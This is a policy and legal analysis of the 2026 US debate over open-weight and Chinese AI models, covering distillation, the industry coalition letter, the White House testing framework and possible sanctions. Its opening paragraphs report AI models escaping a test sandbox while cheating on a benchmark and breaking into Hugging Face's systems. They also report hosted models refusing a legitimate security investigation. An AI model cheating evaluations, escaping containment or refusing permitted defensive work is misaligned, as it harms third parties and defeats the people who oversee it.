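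An incident earlier that month seemed to prove them right. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

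To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face first tried to analyze its log of the attack with leading AI models through commercial APIs. The requests included real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI did in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the attack data or exposed credentials left the company's systems.

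Nvidia drew a broader conclusion from this incident than it supports. On 27 July the company launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that would build open security tools, and called on regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*). The incident shows only that Hugging Face needed a competent model that would do the work and that it could run privately. GLM-5.2 was much weaker at cyberattacks than the best American models, but it was good enough to read a log. It would have complied with an attacker's requests just as readily, and Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed labs could deal with the refusals by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer filters, although those teams would still have to send sensitive data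 to someone else's servers.

The coalition also cited the history of open-source software, in which public scrutiny has helped to find and fix flaws. But nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, observed that the signatories had in effect replaced "transparent, therefore safe" with "testable, therefore safe". Testing is still valuable, and outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one.

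The bigger difference is how well a flaw can be fixed after someone finds it. When the maintainers of a web server publish a fix, users install it and attackers lose a target. If researchers discover that an open model will help design a weapon, its developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants that help will keep the old one.

In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei said biology worried him most because a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences take years even when governments hurry. He thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. Neither he nor the coalition offered measurements, and the balance may well be different in computer security, where defenders can repair software in days, than in biology.

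The signatories admitted that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they answered that defenders need comparable models. Giving defenders that access is a real benefit of openness, but it doesn't make a release easier to undo. The signatories also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for a closed model, which its owner can withdraw when harm appears, but it comes too late for an open one.

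This is the weakest part of the letter. It gives a good reason to test very capable models before release, but it does little to support a ban on using them afterwards. Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights three days after the letter, and no American regulator could stop it.

### The paragraph on distillation

The coalition discussed distillation in five sentences near the end of the letter. The signatories defined it broadly, as using one model's outputs to help train or improve another, and described it as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They contrasted it with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they said raised legitimate concerns. They wrote that policymakers should address these concerns through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

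The signatories criticised only "unlawful" conduct and did not define the word. A lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names and trains a model on the answers breaks the owner's terms of use, but whether it breaks any law is disputed. If it doesn't, the signatories' criticism does not cover it. They could have named the conduct they objected to, such as using false identities or evading a block. Kratsios came closer to doing so two days earlier, when he condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" (quoted by Axios). His test depends on how a company obtains the answers, so it can apply before any court has ruled.

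Huxiu accused the signatories of including fraud in their broad definition of building on earlier work. That is a little unfair, because the signatories distinguished the two with the words "By contrast". But they gave readers no way to tell one from the other.

The letter's passage on distillation was vague, which made it easy to accept. A targeted legal framework could mean sanctions on Moonshot, and a commercial one could mean paid licences to train on a model's outputs or stricter checks on new accounts. Amodei, who wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", wrote that targeted legal and commercial frameworks were the same measure he had proposed. Willison read the passage as supporting distillation and called it the letter's one surprise.

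The letter does not mention China, although officials were reviving measures aimed at Chinese models. It also does not name Moonshot or DeepSeek, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. A company could therefore sign without defending Moonshot or taking a view on whether it had copied Fable. The coalition also avoided the objections specific to Chinese models, such as the fear of hidden backdoors or of depending on a rival country's technology. Someone could agree with all of the letter's claims about open weights and still want to ban Chinese models, in the hope that American developers would fill the gap.

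The coalition's language was not distinctively American either, since Xi Jinping had told a conference in Shanghai a week before the letter that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

Willison says Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. The other original signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, the French developer Mistral, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Huxiu says the two investors took the lead in founding, also signed. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true only of models they had developed themselves, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service,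 Azure.

OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that he was "glad to see this", according to The National (2026). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined 24 July, listed OpenAI among 32 signatories. Google joined over the weekend. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had signed by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Willison gave the total as 235 on 2 August, and a day later Microsoft's copy of the letter showed more than 270 (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

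These numbers show that support was broad, but they are weak evidence of how strong it was, because signers gave up nothing and made no commitments. Journalists Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, and 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, looked at what the companies had to gain. The table combines their accounts with reporting by Axios.

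| Group | How it makes money | What open models do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model | Create more buyers, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are looking to rely less on its chips |
| Microsoft and other cloud companies | Rent out servers and access to models | Bring in hosting fees and reduce dependence on any one closed lab |
| Meta | Gives away its Llama models | Put pressure on rivals that charge for theirs |
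| Start-ups such as Replit, and their investors | Build products on other companies' models | Cut costs and improve their bargaining position |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Sell access to closed models | Threaten their prices while both prepare to sell shares to the public |

Nvidia had also announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years to develop open-weight models, according to 吕, who sees this partly as a way to make its hardware the standard. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Forlini in franker terms than the letter's that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that everyone in the business would welcome the pressure Chinese models could put on prices.

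Axios suggested that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. The companies in the table mostly fit this pattern, but OpenAI and Anthropic make money in the same way and only one of them signed. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, even though each owns part of a closed lab that cheap open models could hurt. A company's commercial motive doesn't determine whether its argument is sound. Nvidia, for example, would sell more chips if open models were widespread, whether or not those models helped defenders.

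### OpenAI before and after signing

Days before it signed the letter, OpenAI had sounded much like Anthropic. One of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). A spokesperson was more moderate in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, saying that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models. The company didn't explain how the framework would treat open models. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini, who was there, took this as opposition to a ban, though Brockman didn't explicitly say so.

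OpenAI signed the letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, summarising the New York Times, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. The lobbying didn't contradict the letter's text, which never mentions Chinese models, but it was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the campaign. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may also have signed because it worried about officials deciding which models companies could offer, after it had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

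Congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that by October OpenAI had also stopped pushing for controls on chip exports to China. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, presents this as helping Nvidia, whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

### Anthropic's alternative

Amodei published Anthropic's position on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. His second concern was the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither threat, because an army can train its models in secret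 and people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

Instead he asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that an authoritarian state was backing the distillation operations. This was a stronger claim than the three security agencies made in September, when they said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the operations.

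Amodei's position is more consistent than his critics allowed, but stricter than his opening denial suggests. In June, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. For an open model that failed, this would amount to a ban. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to work, but it would be hard to extend to China. He hoped that Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Without such cooperation, the rule would bind American developers of open models while Moonshot could publish as before.

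Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, called Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible. It also warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

Sacks had given up his title as Trump's "AI czar" by July but still advised the president and co-chaired his council of science advisers. On 17 July he called K3's results "concerning" and blamed American policy, including a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Two days later he accused the leading closed labs of seeking regulatory capture, writing that they were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

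The best evidence for the charge against Anthropic comes from one of the sources in Axios' report of 20 July, who said that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source is anonymous and Axios doesn't say which labs were involved, so the account doesn't prove the charge, but it casts some doubt on Amodei's denial.

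Anthropic's record before K3 counts somewhat in its favour. Amodei had set out the same fears in an essay six months earlier, when Chinese competition was less of a threat to Anthropic's sales. The testing proposals he praised would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, but they would still apply to K3, the sort of rival a closed lab has most reason to fear. Sacks invests in AI himself, so he isn't a neutral judge of other people's motives either.

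In August Sacks said, in agreement with Amodei, that restrictions on open models would "do nothing to stop Chinese labs from shipping the next Kimi", according to Webull. He argued that the restrictions would instead cripple American start-ups such as Harvey that build on open models.

### The August framework

The administration had stated its position publicly before the letter appeared. Bessent took a similar position to Kratsios. He wrote that the government supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. He reserved sanctions for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft.

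According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks privately debating broader measures. These included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese makers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

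On 4 August officials briefed AI companies on a framework for testing new models before release. Trump had called for it in an executive order of 2 June, which Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) describe in *New AI Executive Order*. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before launch. During that time it must limit which employees can use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who has access.

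According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The White House decided not to publish the document (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), so the public knows its contents only from people who attended the briefings.

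Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes an exemption from the White House's AI review for American open models, while Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese open models are exempt too. Both accounts are right if the framework covers only closed models.

This is an odd safety policy, because the government will test models that their owners can still correct or withdraw but not models that nobody can recall. The omission makes little difference to Chinese labs, which were unlikely to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The omission matters more to American developers of open models, who have one less review before a release they can't undo.

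Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But the exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

### How much the letter changed

The coalition can take little credit for the distinction between open models and covert distillation, because Kratsios had drawn it in NSTM-4 in April and repeated it two days before the letter. Officials had also stopped the four earlier plans in 2025 without needing a letter.

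The evidence that the coalition shaped the framework is circumstantial. Huang met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before the briefing, and Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on 4 August. But the executive order dated from early June, and the framework was already nearly complete when Forlini wrote about it on 28 July. Nobody has reported when officials decided to leave open models out.

The industry probably had more influence on the measures that officials dropped. The Times reports that officials considered sanctions and a cloud ban, companies protested, and the administration then changed course. Its account relies on more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, and those in industry may have overstated their success. Much of the protest was private. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta made their case in messages, phone calls and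 video conferences, and a group of start-ups had appealed to the White House before the letter came out. The letter made this campaign public and attached a long list of names to it, but its separate effect is impossible to measure.

Diplomacy is another possible reason for the retreat. Industry officials told the Times that they expected no hard measures before Xi's visit in September. If the visit had been the only obstacle, the administration could have acted soon afterwards, but by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The September advisory came closest to any of the four plans from 2025, but an advisory doesn't require American companies to stop using any model.

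## Whether distillation is unlawful, and what sanctions on the labs would do

The coalition asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", but no American statute mentions distillation. A lab suing Moonshot, or a prosecutor charging it, would have to use laws developed for other kinds of copying and intrusion. No court appears to have ruled on covert distillation by a Chinese lab, but officials and analysts often call it illegal. The America First Policy Institute, for example, writes of "illegal distillation" and cites reports that Chinese developers violated American companies' terms of service.

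### Breach of contract

Breach of the labs' terms of service is the easiest claim to prove. A company suing for breach of contract generally has to show that a contract existed, that it kept its own side, that the other party broke a term, and that it lost something as a result. Anyone who opens an account with an American lab accepts the lab's terms, and a ban on using answers to develop competing models leaves little room to argue that the terms allow distillation for that purpose.

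Proving who agreed to the terms is harder. If a reseller opened the account, the reseller accepted the terms, and the lab that bought the answers may never have agreed to them. The contract also doesn't bind someone who trains a model on answers a customer posted online.

Damages would also be hard to prove. The distiller paid for its queries, directly or through a reseller, so the model's owner would have to show what it lost to the competing model. That loss depends on how much the competitor gained from the answers, which outsiders cannot measure.

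Copyright law may also block claims that distillation breaches a lab's terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social media company X against Bright Data, which collects and sells public web data. The judge reasoned that X could not use its terms to control copying that federal copyright law does not prohibit. A distiller could make the same argument about Claude's answers. But other courts have enforced contracts that restrict the use of uncopyrighted material, so the question is open.

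Even a lab that won might collect little. Moonshot is based in Beijing, and Chinese courts have enforced American judgments only occasionally.

### Copyright in model outputs

To win a copyright case, a plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. An AI company would struggle to prove that it owns a copyright in its model's output. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). When a user types one question and Claude writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, no human wrote that reasoning. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't generally make the user the author either.

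Even if copyright did protect a model's answers, the model's owner might already have transferred it to users. OpenAI's terms at the end of 2024 assigned users any rights the company had in the answers they requested.

Copyright also doesn't cover methods, such as checking arithmetic before answering, that a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. An American lab would also be reluctant to argue in court that training on someone else's text infringes copyright, because it defends its own training as fair use.

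### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue under federal law anyone who improperly acquires, uses or discloses their secrets. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, and it must be valuable because others do not know it. "Improper means" include misrepresentation, so opening accounts under false names would qualify. They don't include reverse engineering, such as taking apart a product to learn how it works.

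It is hard to identify a trade secret that distillation takes. A model's weights would qualify, but a distiller never obtains them. Ordinary answers are hard to call secret, since the owner sells them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger candidate because their owners withhold them. But a distiller may obtain only a plausible reconstruction of a trace, as DeepSeek allegedly did from Claude, and that may not reveal the original.

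An American lab could still cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) to argue that the scale of copying matters. In that case, competitors had used a bot to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court said that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison with distillation is imperfect, because Claude composes its answers on request and does not retrieve them from a database.

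Whether model outputs contain trade secrets also affects sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends that officials consider designating distillers under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law requires the president to sanction foreign companies responsible for significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy, so it doesn't apply to a distiller that took no trade secrets.

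### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year.

Misusing an account does not by itself violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database had not broken the Act, because his job entitled him to obtain that information, whatever his reason for wanting it. By the same logic, a paying customer with a valid account probably doesn't commit computer fraud by training a model on Claude's answers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not bringing charges under the Act over a breach of terms of service alone.

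The legal claim is stronger after the owner has shut someone out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A lab that opens new accounts whenever Anthropic closes the old ones is behaving much like Power Ventures. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a lab that buys access from a reseller, because the lab may never log in to Anthropic's systems itself.

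A prosecutor might do better with wire fraud law, which forbids schemes to obtain money or property through material lies sent over a network. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to obtain a contract can be guilty of fraud without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss, so paying the full price is no longer a complete defence. The prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that access to a model, or the text it returns, counts as property.

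The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has recommended referring cases of covert distillation to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so charges would mainly restrict where a lab's staff could travel. Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, judges the computer fraud and trade secret statutes "likely not enough" against coordinated, industrial-scale extraction. A legislative proposal printed in the Senate's Congressional Record in 2026, available on govinfo, would define unauthorised access to AI to include some kinds of systematic querying, apparently to address a perceived gap in the law.

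### The objection that American labs also copied

American labs trained their models largely on text that other people wrote. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse the labs of taking almost all of it without consent or payment. If that was acceptable, it is hard to see why a Chinese lab should need permission to learn from Claude's answers.

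The usual reply is that fraudulent access is a separate wrong. Suppose two people learn a restaurant's recipes by eating there often and working them out at home, but one of them has been banned and keeps returning under false names. Even if the restaurant borrowed most of its recipes from other restaurants, only the banned customer has deceived it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues along these lines that the United States should punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation itself alone.

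The reply is sound, but if breaking a website's terms and evading its blocks are wrong, they are wrong for American companies too. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained on users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement and had kept collecting them after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. The reply also justifies penalties only for people who lie about who they are or get round a block. It doesn't show that an honest customer should face sanctions for training on answers it paid for.

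### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in Congress goes beyond that narrow rule. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee. It would have the government identify foreign distillers and consider sanctions against them, but it would not make distillation a crime or give American labs a new right to sue. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) sets out four steps.

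1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State determines which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" and which have supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. The Secretary publishes the attackers' names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List.
3. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department reports the findings to Congress, and the End-User Review Committee, the group of agencies that controls the Entity List, votes on whether to add certain attackers and account suppliers.
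4. The president may block the property of the entities that the government has identified, using IEEPA.

The bill defines an extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. Because violating the terms is enough, the bill covers customers who are honest about who they are as well as fraudulent ones. It sets no minimum number of queries and applies to foreigners from any country. A graduate student in Munich who used her own name and trained a small research model on 5,000 answers could qualify as an attacker, although an American student who did the same could not. Sanctions against the student in Munich are unlikely, but the Center for Data Innovation has reason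 to want changes that would protect legitimate research.

The bill also lets the government infer a distiller's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of queries, the use of coordinated accounts and any match with another model's development. Anthropic relied on much the same evidence in February. The government would therefore not have to prove that a lab had trained a model on the answers, which account records cannot show.

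Just Security considers the assessment useful even if no sanctions follow, because it would produce findings on each lab's methods and how much it depends on distillation. The public now relies largely on the word of the companies that say they were copied. But the State Department could not publish those companies' confidential information without their permission, and the report to Congress could have a classified annex. The public list might therefore contain names but little evidence, like the September advisory.

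The bill's timing could also exclude earlier campaigns. The Attackers List covers attacks "in the past year". If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June and the Entity List vote by 30 July. Read literally, the one-year period would barely include Moonshot's alleged use of Fable in July 2026. It would miss the campaigns that the security agencies dated to 2025, such as DeepSeek's, unless the labs had continued them.

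The required vote appears narrower still. Its wording refers to attacks the government finds after completing the first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only 30 days would remain before the vote. Just Security reads the provision as covering entities identified throughout the assessment process, which may well be what Huizenga intended. Either way, the committee could list earlier offenders under its existing powers, and the bill's blocking provision covers past attacks.

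### Where the bill stood in December 2026

IAPS reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43 to 0 after a meeting on 22 April. A bill tracker, The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), still lists a full House vote as pending.

In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. His text, published in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), moved the lead role from the State Department to the Commerce Department but left the rest largely unchanged. The next day, in FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a coalition asked congressional leaders to include it. They don't appear to have succeeded in the House. The list of floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's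 *H.R. 8800* has only one from Huizenga, about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain.

The distillation bill did no better in the Senate. A July news report, reposted by Sen. Banks's office as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), named three chip-export bills that senators expected to add to their version of the defence bill, but did not mention Huizenga's. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. A month later, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the final bill without new chip controls. So the distillation bill was not law at the start of December, and neither chamber's defence bill is known to contain it. Negotiators could still add it to the final text.

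### What the Entity List would and would not stop

The administration can put a lab on the Entity List without Huizenga's bill. A majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company, though removing one takes a unanimous vote. Axios reported in July that listing the Chinese labs would in effect have cut off American access to them without a licence, and The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* included listing among the measures that could amount to a ban.

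Putting a Chinese lab on the Entity List would generally not bar Americans from using its models. The list restricts what people may send to a company. A supplier needs a licence to export American goods, software or technology to a listed firm, and the Commerce Department usually refuses to grant one. An American who downloads the firm's model is receiving something, and running the model on a server in the United States exports nothing to China.

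Nearly two years on the Commerce Department's Entity List did not stop Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, from improving its models or Americans from downloading them. The department listed the company in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee complained that the weights of Zhipu's newest model were publicly available, and reported that an American developer had found the model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks.

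Listing Moonshot would still have some effect. Moonshot would need a licence even for weaker American chips that other Chinese companies can buy freely. An American company would need a licence to send Moonshot a privately improved version of Kimi, but could normally publish the same version for everyone, because American export rules generally exempt published material. Just Security expects cloud providers and model platforms that do business with a listed lab to have to do considerable screening. Some would probably drop the lab's models to avoid this.

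Officials may want to deter regulated companies from using Chinese labs' models without banning them. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted a policy of creating "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He warned that too much risk would scare away the large cloud companies and push start-ups towards less reliable hosts. If Ball's prediction holds, Axios' sources could be right about the practical effect on banks and hospitals, even though those institutions could still legally use the models.

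### What blocking sanctions would do

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft", as Fedasiuk recounts. The strongest sanction he could impose is blocking under IEEPA, which freezes a foreign company's property in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with property in which the company has an interest.

Bessent could sanction the labs without first proving theft in court. The president must declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury can then designate companies using secret evidence. A 2015 executive order already provides for sanctions over the cyber-enabled misappropriation of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Fedasiuk therefore has a good case that the government already has the powers it needs, though a sanctioned lab could argue that answers it paid for are not trade secrets.

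Blocking a lab would restrict its American business much more than putting it on the Entity List would. Customers could no longer pay the lab to use its API, and cloud companies could not share revenue with it. Large users whose licences require a separate commercial agreement could not sign one. An American who deliberately broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury could fine companies that broke them by accident.

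A copy of Kimi K3 that an American company has already downloaded is a harder case. Just Security says blocking would raise "hard questions" for firms that have built products on Chinese models with permissive licences. One is whether Moonshot still has an interest in the copy. It may own a copyright in the weights, and its licence may set conditions, but it cannot recall the file and may never earn anything from it. A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), which concerned software that helped people hide cryptocurrency payments. The court ruled that the Treasury could not block programs that nobody could change, control or keep others from using, because they were not property. Downloaded weights are also beyond their maker's control, but a licence gives the maker a legal claim that nobody had over those programs.

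### Whether published weights are informational materials

IEEPA also has an exception that could protect downloads. The president cannot use the law to restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials", whether commercial or not and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs, but the list is open-ended. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the videos people shared on it fell under this exception.

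Moonshot's users could argue that K3 is a published file of numbers, which anyone can copy and study. The government could answer that a model is a tool people use to write software or attack networks, and so has little in common with a film. Treasury regulations for some sanctions programmes already place many software exports outside the exception, and limit the exception to material that is complete at the time of the transaction. A finished K3 file would meet that condition, but an answer from Moonshot's API would not, because it doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. A contract to develop the next model would also fail the condition.

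No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify as informational materials. There is a reasonable case for protecting the free download of a finished model, but a weak one for protecting payments for support, hosting or future versions. Huizenga's bill has exceptions for humanitarian aid and intelligence work but none for informational materials. However, it tells the president to act "pursuant to" IEEPA, so the limits in that law presumably still apply.

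| Activity | If the lab is on the Entity List | If the Treasury blocks the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Selling it American chips or software | Needs a licence, usually refused | Illegal without Treasury permission |
| Paying for its API | Generally legal, if the customer sends no controlled technology | Illegal without Treasury permission |
| Hosting its published model for American customers | Generally legal | Illegal if the lab gets a share of the revenue; otherwise unclear |
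| Running a free copy already downloaded | Legal | Probably legal, but untested |

### The case for escalation

Supporters of sanctions point out that covert distillation is cheap. Even on generous assumptions, MiniMax's alleged campaign cost about $5 million. Just Security argues that only the government can impose penalties large enough to deter a lab. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group, adds that distillation lets China get around export controls on chips. This is a fair point, because a lab that buys answers from an American API is in effect using American chips.

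Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in stages. The government would first put the responsible labs on the Entity List, then impose limited measures under IEEPA, and keep full blocking sanctions in reserve. It could also act against the resellers. The article defends the word "may" in Huizenga's bill because, unlike automatic sanctions, it lets the president bargain by delaying sanctions or offering to drop them if a lab stops.

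The plan depends on knowing whether a lab has stopped distilling. Anthropic can see when accounts become inactive, but that might only mean the lab has switched to a reseller that is harder to detect. A lab could make verifiable commitments, as Just Security suggests, but Moonshot seems unlikely to open its training data to American inspectors.

### The case for restraint

Sanctions would probably achieve less than their supporters hope. Fedasiuk, who favours punishing fraud, expects that ending covert distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Just Security cites research suggesting that open-weight releases spread abilities from the few labs that distil American models to the rest of China's industry. Sanctions on Moonshot, for example, would not stop a lab in Shanghai from learning from a copy of Moonshot's K3 model.

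Much of the burden of sanctions would fall on Americans. Thomson Reuters and Harvey have built legal products on Chinese models, and their lawyers would have to work out whether the companies could keep using and updating those models. Industry groups have warned about the burden on cloud companies. To reduce this burden, Just Security recommends transition periods and general licences, which allow specified dealings with a sanctioned company. China has also threatened to retaliate.

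The thin public evidence is another reason for caution. A government can sanction a company on secret evidence, but allies and American customers would have to trust that the accusation is true, and a mistaken sanction would be hard to undo.

Resellers would make better first targets than labs. Their business is getting around access rules, which might be unlawful even on the reading in the coalition's letter, and no American product depends on their weights. Huizenga's bill covers them, with an exception for services that only help people in countries such as China reach the open internet. Sanctions would not end the trade, since a small reseller can reopen under a new name, but they could make payments harder for the largest networks. They would also test the government's evidence with little harm to American businesses.

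The government does not appear to have sanctioned any lab for distillation. Zhipu's listing came before the 2026 accusations and had a different basis. By mid-October the Commerce Department had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, and in late November the House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending that Washington "impose costs". Just Security concedes that sceptics can point to a long history of weak American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. By December Bessent's threat was more than four months old, and an unfulfilled threat gives the president less to bargain with.

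## Restrictions on using Chinese models in the United States

Several measures would restrict what Americans may do with models that the accused labs have already published, rather than sanction the labs themselves. These measures would be easier to enforce than a penalty against Moonshot because they would apply to federal agencies, government contractors or cloud companies, which American regulators can inspect and fine. By December 2026, only the narrowest of them, a ban on DeepSeek and similar systems in Pentagon work, was federal law.

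### Bans on federal use

A procurement ban works through government contracts. Congress or an agency lists the products it will not accept, contracting officers write the prohibition into contracts, and a supplier that violates it can lose its government business. The ban does not apply to companies that sell nothing to the government.

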